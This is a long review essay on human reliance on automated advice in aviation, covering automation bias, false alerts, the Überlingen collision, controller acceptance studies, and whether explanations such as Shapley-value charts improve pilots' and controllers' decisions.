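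Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. The relationship between these errors and the aid's estimated reliability is less clear, because Skitka's text and her table of correlations seem to give opposite directions for it.

The participants were students doing a simple task, and a certified cockpit system that was wrong or silent in 12 cases out of 100 would not stay in service for long, so the effect may not be the same size for airline crews. But given the fire study, I think crews, too, can have the correct information in view and not use it.

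### A second pilot, a reminder and a sense of responsibility

Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first overlooks, as a second pilot might, by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of task. The second person made no measurable difference. On average, participants made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors, with or without a partner. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, but a first officer has other work too.

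The same experiment tested two simple remedies that a guideline might recommend. Showing half of the participants the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid had no effect on commission errors. Training some participants that they *must* check every instruction did not clearly help either. Only teaching participants about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them helped. Those participants made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Even so, they followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and their omission errors did not fall.

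A sense of personal responsibility might work better than a label. People who know in advance that they will have to justify a decision generally look at more of the evidence, according to research that Mosier and colleagues summarise. In the 1998 simulator study, however, telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found this only in a later analysis of the data. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check, in which case a rule that makes everybody accountable would change little.

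### When monitoring stops

Complacency is a fault in monitoring, in which a user assumes that all is well and too rarely checks the information that would show otherwise. Automation bias is a fault in how someone decides. The two overlap in practice, since a crew that has stopped checking the weather will also find it harder to reject a bad recommendation.

Metzger and Parasuraman studied air traffic controllers working with an imperfect conflict aid in 2005. According to Mosier and colleagues, the controllers were less likely to detect conflicts with automated support than when working manually. Pilots in similar research were less likely to detect engine malfunctions. A safety case therefore cannot be based on the assumption that the controller is an independent second detector who spots conflicts as reliably as without the aid. If the aid misses one conflict in 100 and an unaided controller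 misses one in 50, the chance of both missing it is one in 5,000 only if the aid leaves the controller's vigilance unchanged. These results do not mean that people would be better off without the tools, and Skitka's students were not.

Complacency is more likely when people have several tasks at once and the automation is consistently reliable. Parasuraman and other researchers found this in experiments in the 1990s with a computer task that combined monitoring with other work. Moving the monitored display closer to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, which suggests that where people were looking does not fully explain the complacency.

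Moray and colleagues objected that people *should* monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. If a display is wrong once in 10,000 flights, a pilot who checks it on every flight will find nothing on 9,999 of them and could have used that attention elsewhere. Mosier and colleagues reply that for very reliable aircraft systems this would mean almost no monitoring at all. Both points are reasonable. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fault, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, exceeds the value of using that attention elsewhere. A crew can sensibly ignore the risk of a rare error in the predicted taxi time, but not an equally rare error in the landing distance. However, after years of correct values, crews learn to expect no error in either.

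Looking at the evidence more often would not always help. Manzey and colleagues measured how long people looked at the information that would have exposed an automation failure. People who made a commission error had looked at it for less time than those who avoided one, but some who made the error had looked and apparently not taken it in. Other researchers found that pilots could look at the display of autopilot modes and still not grasp that the mode had changed. A person may also see the contradiction, understand it and decide that the computer is more likely to be right. Designers can help people who never looked by making the evidence easier to find, but this does little for people who saw it and dismissed it.

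### A suggestion that arrives first

Bad planning advice usually doesn't conflict with other instruments the way a false fire warning does, because the computer's figures may all be correct but leave out something important. Layton, Smith and McCoy studied this in 1994 with pilots using a graphical flight-planning tool. Early suggestions from the computer shaped how pilots thought about the problem and drew them towards its plan, even when the plan was poor because the tool's model of the situation was inadequate, as Mosier and colleagues report.

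Of the older experiments, this one is closest to the diversion adviser. Before any advice, the A320 crew asks which of three airports is best. Once C is at the top of the list, the crew naturally asks whether anything is wrong with C, and the long runway, light wind and company mechanics all seem to show that nothing is. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an association of specialists in how people work with technology, describes this as anchoring. People start from the AI's recommendation and then gather information for or against it, which tends to confirm the recommendation. HFES concludes that human judgement and the tool's output are not independent, so a person in the loop cannot be expected to cancel out the tool's faults. The statement summarises earlier research and adds no new experiment, but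 its conclusion fits both the flight-planning study and Skitka's.

High workload appears to make pilots more likely to follow wrong advice. In a 2015 study by Dorneich and colleagues, airline pilots under heavy workload tended to choose the top plan suggested by an information system, even though information was missing and the plan was not the best. When the quality of the system's information was low, the pilots made poorer decisions and did not notice that the system had failed to consider something critical. A diversion after a system failure is likely to combine a busy crew, a ranked list and data of uneven quality.

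### Whether opacity is to blame

None of the older tools was a learned model, and several were hardly opaque. Anyone can understand "gauge 2 is in the red", and the students in Skitka's study could check it by glancing at the same screen, yet they followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. So people over-rely even on transparent tools, and high reliability, divided attention and the convenience of a ready answer seem to be enough to cause this.

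Opacity could still add to the problem. Mosier and colleagues suggest that an opaque interface may encourage people to use automation as a shortcut, though they list it as only one of several possible contributors. More specifically, HFES says that neither the users nor the developers of an opaque model may know in which situations it performs poorly. A captain who doesn't know when to doubt the model can only check its answer against the weather, runway data and fuel, which takes much longer than glancing at a gauge.

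More recent experiments with AI advice help to separate opacity from other causes of over-reliance, although they tested lay people. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 47 participants read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with the help of an AI recommendation. Over 50 tasks, they followed more and more wrong advice and spent less time on each decision. To test whether fatigue was responsible, the researchers split the tasks for one group into ten short sessions at least an hour apart, but over-reliance increased in that group too. The breaks may not have been enough to keep people engaged. If they were, familiarity alone makes people less careful, which would weaken the case that daily use of an adviser like IPAS will teach crews when to trust it.

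Difficulty had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues ran the profession task with 200 people and an image-recognition task with 34, whose mental workload they estimated from brain recordings. In both experiments, people were worse at telling right advice from wrong when the decision was hard. The AI was just as opaque on the easy decisions, so opacity alone cannot explain the difference. People can reject a bad recommendation when they already have some idea of the answer, but they often have none on a hard decision. This matters for diversions because crews mainly need advice when the right airport isn't obvious.

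Srivastava and colleagues improved people's judgement without making the recommender more transparent. Their participants, 90 in each of two experiments, played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer". The computer's assessment of the landing was right every time in one experiment and 60% of the time in the other, where it failed under a condition that participants had to discover. Some participants first received information about dust storms, navigation satellites and the angle of entry. They made better initial and final judgements than those who were given only the proposed landing, and they were better at recognising when the computer was likely to be wrong.

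Knowing more about the situation helped participants, but they learned nothing about the computer's reasoning because it did none; the experimenters had fixed its answers in advance. The computer was wrong 40% of the time, always under the same condition, which makes its errors much easier to detect than those of an adviser that is wrong once in 100 flights for no identified reason. The task also had no time limit, so it is a poor match for a cockpit.

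Pilots do not seem to regard opacity as the main problem with AI. The four professional pilots Zhang interviewed worried more that it would fail in unusual situations where a crew has to depart from standard procedures. Pilots in a later study said they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected having to question each recommendation during a flight. Four interviews are very little evidence, and people can be misled by things they do not worry about, as the pilots who shut down a working engine were by their alerting system.

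The study by Dorneich and colleagues comes closest to testing opacity with pilots. They varied whether the information system gave a rationale for its recommendations. The rationale affected the pilots' trust, at least when the information was poor, but did not affect the quality of their decisions. However, showing a rationale does not make the model itself readable, and a busy crew may not have time to read the rationale.

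A cleaner test would use the weighted sum and the neural network from the diversion example. Two groups of pilots would receive identical recommendations, including identical mistakes, under the same workload. One group would see the weights and scores behind each ranking, and the other would see only the ranking. If both groups followed the wrong recommendations equally often, opacity would not be the cause, and a guideline that dealt only with opacity would leave most of the over-reliance unchanged. If the group with the weights followed fewer wrong recommendations, experimenters would still need to repeat the test with less time, because a captain with four minutes to decide may never look at the weights.

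## Rejecting or ignoring correct advice

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. It accounted for half of the selective crew's mistakes with the 90% adviser. It is hard to count because many overrides are sensible. For example, if a passenger has a heart attack, the captain may be right to override the ranking and fly to Airport B because of its hospital. An override can also turn out badly and still have been reasonable on the evidence at the time. A count of overrides is therefore of little use without establishing what the crew knew and which airport was best.

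A guideline should allow justified rejection. It might reduce rejections caused by too many false alarms, a preference for solving the problem another way, or conflicting advice from another source.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose the diversion adviser also warns crews when their chosen airport will close before they arrive. This danger is present on 1 flight in 1,000. The detector catches 95% of the dangers and falsely alerts on 1% of safe flights. Over 100,000 flights, the results would be:

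| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport closes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Airport stays open | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 9%, although the detector is right on 99% of all flights. Safe flights are so much more common than dangerous ones that 1% of them produces ten times as many alerts as 95% of the dangers. If the danger occurs in a share r of cases, and the detector alerts in a share h of dangerous cases and a share f of safe ones, then:

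share of alerts that are real = r · h / (r · h + (1 − r) · f)

Catching every danger would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting false alerts from 1% of safe flights to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. But the easiest way to cut false alerts is to make the detector less sensitive, which makes it miss more real dangers.

An alert that is probably false can still deserve a response. This one raises the probability that the airport is closed from 0.1% to 8.7%, so responding is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about 11.5 times the burden of responding. Reading the latest weather report easily meets that threshold, but changing course immediately may not.

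About one in 12 of these alerts is real, so a crew that has had ten of them has a 40% chance of never having seen a real one, and may conclude from experience that the alert means nothing. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, asks in *AI in civil aviation* (2025) for trust in proportion to a system's actual capabilities. Here that would mean expecting most alerts to be false and still checking all of them, which is hard for anyone to do.

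### Looking for a "cry wolf" effect

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether false alerts had led American controllers to ignore real ones. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft are about to pass too close to each other. The researchers used radar data from around the time of 497 alerts at five control facilities to record whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how long that took.

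Of the conflict alerts shown to air traffic controllers, 47% were classified as false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss true alerts or respond to them late more often, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

I think this early action explains much of the result. A controller who has been watching two aircraft converge already has a good idea of whether the alert is true, and uses it mainly as a backup. The study is therefore more reassuring about people who can see the danger themselves than about a crew that depends on a tool to learn about fog 200 miles away. Five facilities is also a small sample for this kind of comparison.

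*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a 2007 experiment in which student pilots performed a tracking task, similar to flying, while a cockpit traffic display alerted them to possible conflicts. When the alerts became more prone to error, the students complied with them less and their tracking improved. They had apparently moved their attention to the task where it was more useful.

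Some operational systems also produce far more false alerts than the 47% in the radar study. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en-route facilities were nuisances. The estimates rely partly on whether controllers responded, so they may include some real alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system and judged 313 of them false. Controllers there had two real alerts in 11 months, and the American result does not suggest that they would respond as promptly to a third.

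### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. Zurich air traffic control was handling both aircraft, and its managers had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested. The controller on duty noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend.

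Seconds later, the TCAS units on the two aircraft issued coordinated advisories, "descend" for the Boeing and "climb" for the Tupolev. The Boeing's pilots descended. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that the advisory was to climb, another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the Boeing's first "descend" advisory, and all 71 people on board died.

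The official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives two immediate causes of the Überlingen collision: the controller's late instruction, and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep following that instruction even though it contradicted the crew's TCAS advisory. The controller also lacked essential information. The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent 23 seconds after the advisory, 13 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew never reported its advisory, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

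"Climb" was the right advice largely because the Boeing was descending. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent might have worked too. A crew therefore can't judge its own advisory in isolation, and coordinated advisories protect both aircraft only if both crews follow them. The rules of the time did not make this clear. The BFU found that the TCAS regulations and instructions from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. It concluded that the only possible procedure was to follow the advisory without delay and tell the controller.

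The accident is good evidence that guidelines should require a rule, set in advance, for which source of advice prevails when two conflict. Everyone involved has to learn the same rule, and the person giving the overruled advice needs to know quickly that it no longer applies. If a diversion adviser ranks C first while the airline's dispatcher recommends B by radio, the crew should not have to work out on the spot which to follow.

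The accident is weak evidence about AI. Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand, and the crew apparently kept descending because the controller told them to, with no sign that the opacity of TCAS played a part. The remedy of unconditional obedience doesn't transfer easily either. It suits TCAS because the advisories depend on each other and a crew has only seconds to act. A crew choosing an airport usually has minutes, and can check the weather and the runway. If it had to obey the adviser unconditionally, it would have to follow wrong advice too.

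### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Some users understand the advice but would still do something else. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* distinguishes "what is it doing and why?" from "I would solve this problem differently". A controller with two aircraft on crossing tracks can turn either one left or right, so that it passes in front of or behind the other. Several of these solutions may be safe, and controllers prefer some to others.

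Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), define strategic conformance as how closely the automation's solution and the reasoning behind it match those of the individual user. In an earlier project called MUFASA, they had tested its effect on 16 controllers. The controllers solved simulated conflicts by hand, and later met disguised versions of the same conflicts with advice they believed came from automation. Some of that advice was a replay of their own earlier solutions.

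The controllers accepted these replays of their own decisions more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded faster. But they still rejected 61 of 256 (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the project page for the follow-up study.

Controllers may reject replays of their own earlier solutions because of a bias against machines, but fairly mild inconsistency in their choices would be enough. Suppose a controller solves a conflict one way 86% of the time and another way 14% of the time, and rejects any advice that differs from today's choice. The chance that a replay of an earlier solution differs is 24% (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

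The follow-up tested both explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. They solved the same right-angle conflict by hand four times, with other traffic scenarios in between so that they would not recognise it. Ten were consistent all four times on at least one of the researchers' four ways of comparing solutions. Fewer were consistent on stricter comparisons, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin and colleagues concluded that this variability could explain the MUFASA rejections, as could a poor definition of the "same" solution.

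In a test for bias, five experienced controllers were told that some advice came from a human controller and some from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, whatever the label. They rated the solutions labelled "human" as slightly safer and more like their own, although these were identical to the ones labelled as automated. With only five controllers and one rejection, the test can't rule out a bias, but any bias seems to have had little effect on whether they accepted the advice.

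Matching the user's style had a weaker effect this time. The trainees accepted about 78% of the matching advice and 67% of the advice based on a colleague's different solution. This difference amounted to two recommendations and was far from statistically significant.

These rejections were not necessarily mistakes. The researchers had told participants in the follow-up that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for a better solution. A controller who replaces a workable solution with another may lose a little time and any efficiency the tool offered. The 23.8% therefore measures how often participants disagreed with the advice and can't be treated as a rate of harmful under-reliance.

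### MAHALO and machine learning

The MAHALO project repeated the idea with machine learning in the early 2020s. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden and had usable data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received advice from three sources: a personal model of their own habits, a group model of their colleagues' habits, and an optimised model designed for safe separation with small detours, without regard to anyone's preferences.

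The researchers also varied how much of the reasoning behind the advice appeared on the screen. The simplest version showed a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of which headings and speeds were free of conflict, and the fullest also added text that included how far apart the aircraft should pass.

Controllers did not consistently agree most with the advice from their personal model. In one Italian scenario, they agreed most with the optimised advice and rated it as more like their own solutions than the personal model's advice. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed least with the optimised advice, and in the other they agreed least with the group model's advice.

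A likely reason is that the optimised model behaved differently in the two countries. In Italy its target separation was roughly 7 nautical miles, and it recommended a small turn early. In Sweden its target was about 10.5 nautical miles, and it gave its advice late. Controllers whose usual separation was close to the model's target generally responded better to its advice, so separation distance may matter more to them than which aircraft turns.

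Giving controllers more information about the reasons for the advice had no clear overall effect on acceptance. If anything, acceptance fell, perhaps because a controller who sees the target distance can also see that it is the "wrong" one. Westin and colleagues argue that a display should support an informed decision, which will sometimes mean rejecting the advice.

The researchers conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. Their mixed results only partly support this. The results also show little about how well a machine could learn a controller's style, because the team had too little data to train stable personal models and instead built them from patterns it found in each controller's solutions. An earlier experiment did train individual models for 12 novices, and the models predicted the most consistent novices best.

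### A tool that makes the same mistakes as its user

Another MAHALO paper, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, sorts AI tools by transparency and by conformance, or how closely they match the controller. It calls a tool with high conformance and low transparency "confusing" because the tool is "doing the right thing" for reasons the user can't see. It calls a tool with low conformance and high transparency "peculiar" because the tool does something strange for clear reasons. This classification equates matching the controller with being right, but the controller may be wrong.

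Suppose a captain would choose the wrong airport 10 times in 100. An adviser that perfectly imitates the captain would recommend the wrong airport in the same ten cases, so it would correct nothing and probably make the captain more confident. A second adviser that is also wrong 10 times in 100, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the captain's, would be right in about nine of the captain's ten bad cases. The captain would almost certainly accept the imitator's advice more often, even though it is useless as a check. The network trained on past diversions has a milder form of this problem, because it imitates a whole airline's crews instead of one captain.

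In their 2015 paper, Westin and colleagues concede that conformance does not measure the quality of a decision and will sometimes reproduce human errors. They suggest high conformance when a tool is new, then a gradual shift towards better solutions as trust grows. This might keep users from rejecting a good tool in its first months. But their trust would come from a period when the tool's advice mostly matched their own judgement, which is no evidence that the advice is right when it starts to differ. Westin and colleagues also warn that personal tools could make it harder for one controller to take over traffic from another, because the second has to understand what the first was doing.

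It seems safer to let controllers set only the separation distance, within safe limits, and have the tool work out the rest independently. This would remove a common source of disagreement without copying everything else the controller does. The MAHALO team proposes research on something similar.

### What professionals say and what they do

EASA asked aviation professionals how they feel about AI and summarised the result as about two-thirds of respondents "rejecting at least one AI scenario". CAPA gives the figure as 66.7%. The full report, Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, also gives "two thirds" in its summary, but a later chapter gives 171 of 231 respondents, or 74%. The report does not reconcile the two figures.

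The survey ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024. EASA sent it to its AI community and advertised it online. Respondents had to be aviation professionals with some connection to AI. Over three-quarters were senior staff, and a similar share worked directly with AI systems. Respondents volunteered, so their answers may not represent pilots and controllers in general.

Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for eight imaginary scenarios on a scale from 1 to 7, and an acceptance score of 1 to 3 counted as rejection. With eight scenarios, two-thirds of respondents could reject at least one even if few rejected any given scenario. If everyone had an independent 13% chance of rejecting each scenario, 67% would reject at least one. Opinions are not independent, so the real rates per scenario may well be higher, but the two-thirds figure is compatible with each scenario being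 accepted by a majority.

Respondents were lukewarm about AI, with average scores of 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust. They liked it least where it replaced them in air traffic control and might erode their skills, and best for assigning airlines to airport terminals. The scenario closest to cockpit advice scored 4.27 for acceptance, but it had AI automatically taking over to abandon a landing, which goes well beyond advising.

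Many of the objections were not about whether the advice was correct. In one scenario, AI monitored a pilot's body to estimate workload, and respondents worried about privacy and their careers. A pilot can reasonably refuse such monitoring and still follow good diversion advice. Of the 2,395 comments that Berlenga sorted, 30% concerned the AI system itself, 28% its effects on people, and 6% risks to aviation safety. Respondents were much more certain about regulation, which at least 80% wanted in every scenario where EASA asked about it.

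These attitudes do not reliably predict what people do with advice on the screen. Two of the controllers in the 2015 study said they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with. Controllers may also describe their own habits inaccurately. Seven of the 14 always solved the test conflict by having aircraft A pass behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked afterwards, nobody said they would do that, and four said they would do the opposite.

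EASA also plans to survey the public. According to the Romanian news site Money.ro, the survey is due in 2026 and has five scenarios: drones that land themselves safely, traffic planning before flights, predictive maintenance, aircraft that taxi autonomously, and airport planning. The results will not decide whether a system is certified. None of the scenarios involves advice to a pilot in flight, so designers could not learn from the results whether crews will reject correct advice to divert.

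## Explanations: what they show and whether they improve decisions

The third step in the argument for guidelines is that a tool's design can change how people rely on it. The most obvious design change is to explain the tool's advice. Many studies measure whether people like an explanation or trust the tool. That is easier than measuring whether they get better at telling right advice from wrong, but it doesn't show whether explanations improve decisions.

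### Readable models, transparent screens and added reasons

People call at least three different designs "explainable". An interpretable model is one that its users can follow directly, such as the weighted sum. A transparent interface shows the data behind the advice, including their source and age, and can be used with any kind of model. A post-hoc explanation uses a second calculation to estimate what drove a finished model's output. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction between a model's explainability, the explanations themselves and the interface that presents them.

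A product can have one of these without the others. The IPAS page that lists the factors behind an airport's rating is a transparent interface, even though a crew may not be able to retrace the rating. An airline could also use the weighted sum but show its crews only "C", and they would gain nothing from the model being readable.

Developers would need a post-hoc explanation for the diversion network, because showing a pilot its 14,301 weights and constants would be pointless. But that explanation is an estimate and has its own errors. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) mentions two common criticisms of post-hoc methods: their explanations may not match how the model works, and may contain too little information to support a decision. Developers use these methods anyway because interpretable models are hard to build for complex tasks.

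### Three ways to explain the choice of Airport C

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) defines feature-based explanations as scores or weights that describe how much each feature contributed to a decision. For Airport C, the screen might show a long green bar for the runway, a shorter one for the wind and a red one for the distance. The crew can read this quickly and would notice if the fog forecast had no bar.

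A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the facts that would change the advice. In the weighted sum, B overtakes C if either C's weather score falls from 8 to below 6 or its runway score falls from 9 to below 7.8. Software that looks for the smallest change would choose the runway score. But the runway's length will not change in the next 40 minutes, while fog may well arrive, so someone has to tell the software which changes are plausible.

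Example-based explanations show similar cases from the training data, such as three earlier flights with the same hydraulic fault that diverted to airports like C. Pilots already learn from accounts of other flights, so these explanations might suit them. But the examples depend on how the software measures similarity. Three flights with the same fault and a long runway, all in clear weather, would look like strong support for C but would contain no information about fog. The examples would also repeat any poor choices that crews made.

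### Dividing 50 points between runway and weather

Many feature-based explanations use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members. In an explanation, the members are the input factors and the winnings are the points in the score. The credit for factor i is:

credit(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

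Here n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors that leaves out i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is how many points S adds to the score. The sum runs over every possible S. The result is the average amount the score rises when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the factors one at a time.

Suppose that a good runway alone adds 10 points to an airport's score, good weather alone adds 20, and the two together add 50. With two factors there are only two orders:

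| Order | Points when runway joins | Points when weather joins |
|---|---|---|
| Runway first | 10 | 40 |
| Weather first | 30 | 20 |
| Average (the credit) | 20 | 30 |

The credits always add up to the total, here 50, and the crew would see a bar of 20 for the runway and 30 for the weather. But neither factor can add more than 20 points on its own, so at least 30 of the 50 points depend on having both, which the bars do not show. If fog arrived, the airport would lose 40 points, because a good runway in bad weather is worth only 10, but a captain who reads "weather 30" might expect it to lose 30.

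A different model, which simply adds 20 points for a good runway and 30 for good weather, would produce the same chart. In that model, fog really would lower the score by 30 points. The chart is calculated correctly for both models, but a pilot could not use it to tell them apart.

Real tools have more factors, which requires further approximations. Forty inputs form about 1.1 trillion different sets, so software usually tries only a sample of them. It also needs a way to leave out the weather when the network expects a weather value. Software commonly substitutes values from other cases, but this can create situations that never occur, such as dense fog with unlimited visibility, and the network's output for them may mean very little.

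### Eighteen pilots and two versions of IPAS

Ternus tested whether explanatory detail changes pilots' trust in the version of IPAS for ordinary flights. Nineteen professional pilots took part, and she excluded one because of an interface fault. The others formed two groups of nine, matched as far as possible by age and attitude to AI. Both groups saw a timeline of coming events, the status of the destination and a list of nearby airports. One group could also open a page showing each message's data source and a confidence scale, and another page showing the factors behind each airport's rating.

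Each pilot flew two scenarios in a flat-panel simulator of an A320-family cockpit. In one, the crosswind at Munich rose above the company's limit towards the end of a flight from Dublin. In the other, early in a flight from Madrid to Munich, the system reported that snow had closed one runway at Munich and would probably close both. Ternus wrote the system's messages by hand, with help from two pilots and an aerospace engineer, rather than having an AI generate them.

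The system scored 75.49 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where a score over 68 is above average, and 16 of the 18 pilots said they would like to use it regularly. Trust hardly differed between the groups. On one direct question about trust, both groups averaged 3.67 on a five-point scale after the first flight and 3.78 after the second. Ternus used four trust questionnaires and found a significant difference on only one question, which asked whether pilots had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second flight, the group with more detail averaged 3.78 on this question and the other group averaged 2.67. Two of the pilots whose ratings changed had forgotten about the message page during the first flight and used it only after a reminder.

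That one difference is weak evidence. The trust questionnaires contain about 40 questions, and the pilots answered them twice. Even 20 independent comparisons would have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck. Her result for nine pilots against nine also passes the 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, according to the usual tables, which ignore tied answers.

The absence of other differences is weak evidence too. On a trust questionnaire designed for air traffic management, the group given more detail scored about half a standard deviation higher after the first flight. A comparison of two groups of nine would detect a real difference of that size only about one time in six. Ternus would have needed roughly 64 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

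A small sample is much better at finding faults in a design. A problem that affects 30% of pilots has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in a group of nine. Several pilots in the study forgot they could click on a message for more detail, and some overlooked new messages when only a number on an icon changed. In interviews, all nine pilots with the extra pages said the pages were helpful, and they particularly valued the data source. In the other group, four asked for some kind of original data source, and most clicked on an airport's status to look for details, although nobody had told them they could.

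Ternus measured only the pilots' own opinions, not how often they followed right or wrong advice, so even a large difference in trust would not have shown the effect on reliance. One pilot might trust the system more because the data source lets him catch its mistakes, and another because its screens look thorough.

### Highlights that helped on easy decisions

Zhang and colleagues did measure reliance in the profession task they gave to 200 lay people. For 97 of them, a feature-based explanation highlighted the words in each biography that counted most for and against the AI's recommendation. Five of the 19 recommendations each person saw were wrong.

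To choose these wrong recommendations, the researchers ran a small preliminary test without AI and kept only biographies on which most people had disagreed with the model's wrong answer. Someone who agreed with the model in the main experiment had therefore probably followed it instead of making the same mistake independently. The researchers measured difficulty by how much participants disagreed when they labelled some biographies without AI. A biography had a difficulty of 0 if everyone gave the same answer, and 0.5 if 60% chose the most popular of the five professions.

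On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights followed less of the wrong advice than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones, people with highlights followed slightly more of the wrong advice. Both groups did worse than people who had no AI, even on the easy biographies.

The evidence for this pattern is modest. The narrowing of the advantage was significant for agreement with the wrong advice (p = 0.039) but not for choosing the right profession (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared how much each version increased agreement with the wrong answer relative to no AI. They found no significant difference between the versions in any group. They left the right recommendations out of the analysis, so the highlights could have made people reject more of those as well.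 In a second experiment that Zhang describes, in which 34 people did an image-recognition task, explanations had no significant effect.

The model in the biography experiment gave each word a weight and added the weights up, much like the weighted sum for airports, so it was not particularly opaque. The people who followed its wrong advice on hard biographies could see roughly which words had produced the answer, but they did not know whether those words should have. For example, a biography that mentions both patients and students might belong to a physician or a professor, and highlighting "patients" does little to show which.

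Other experiments found a clearer benefit from explanations. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* summarises work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people engage with explanations when they are easier to understand or when more is at stake. Zhang and colleagues report that in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, explanations that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced over-reliance on the AI in difficult mazes. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with suggestions from a tool. Partial explanations reduced their over-reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it further.

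A maze has one solution, and a person can trace the suggested path to see whether it reaches the exit. Most spelling rules are just as easy to check once somebody points them out. The hard biographies had no such test, which would explain most of the disagreement between these results.

A diversion involves both kinds of problem. "Airport A's runway is 200 metres shorter than the landing distance you need" is easy to check and would quickly expose a wrong recommendation. "C's light wind outweighs its fog risk" is a judgement, and the crew can't tell from a bar chart of the factors whether it is a good one. If the results of experiments with lay people also apply to pilots, explanations should help most with mistakes that a simple filter could also catch.

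### Controllers who preferred the plainest display

The European project ARTIMATION tested explanations with people much closer to the job. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe a test with 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. (The abstract reverses the two numbers.) A genetic algorithm, a search method that needs no training data, proposed the solutions. It generates many sets of flight paths, scores them on conflict duration, path length and number of turns, then repeatedly alters and recombines sets, mostly the best-scoring ones.

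The participants saw these solutions on three displays. The plainest showed only the proposed paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict, based on all the paths the algorithm had tried. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with less efficient alternatives and the last moment when a solution would still work. After watching 45 seconds of traffic and studying a display for up to a minute, participants drew the solution they would use.

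Trust did not differ significantly between the three displays. Participants understood the plain display better than the storyboard, and rated it more acceptable than either of the others. All 11 experienced controllers preferred it in the discussions afterwards, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also wanted the plain display for future use. Brain recordings suggested instead that the experienced controllers reacted slightly more favourably to the storyboard, but that difference was not significant.

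The experienced controllers also objected to the algorithm's tendency to turn few aircraft. They preferred to spread small changes over several so as not to penalise one flight heavily. A clearer display of the algorithm's solution would only have made this disagreement more obvious. Fuller explanations had no clear overall effect on acceptance in the MAHALO tests either.

Hurter and colleagues measured understanding, agreement and acceptance, but did not test whether the displays helped anyone detect a bad solution. The participants had little training with the two unfamiliar displays and worked on one conflict at a time. The test is good evidence that experienced controllers don't want to read a storyboard while directing traffic. Several controllers thought the fuller displays would be more useful in training, where there is less time pressure.

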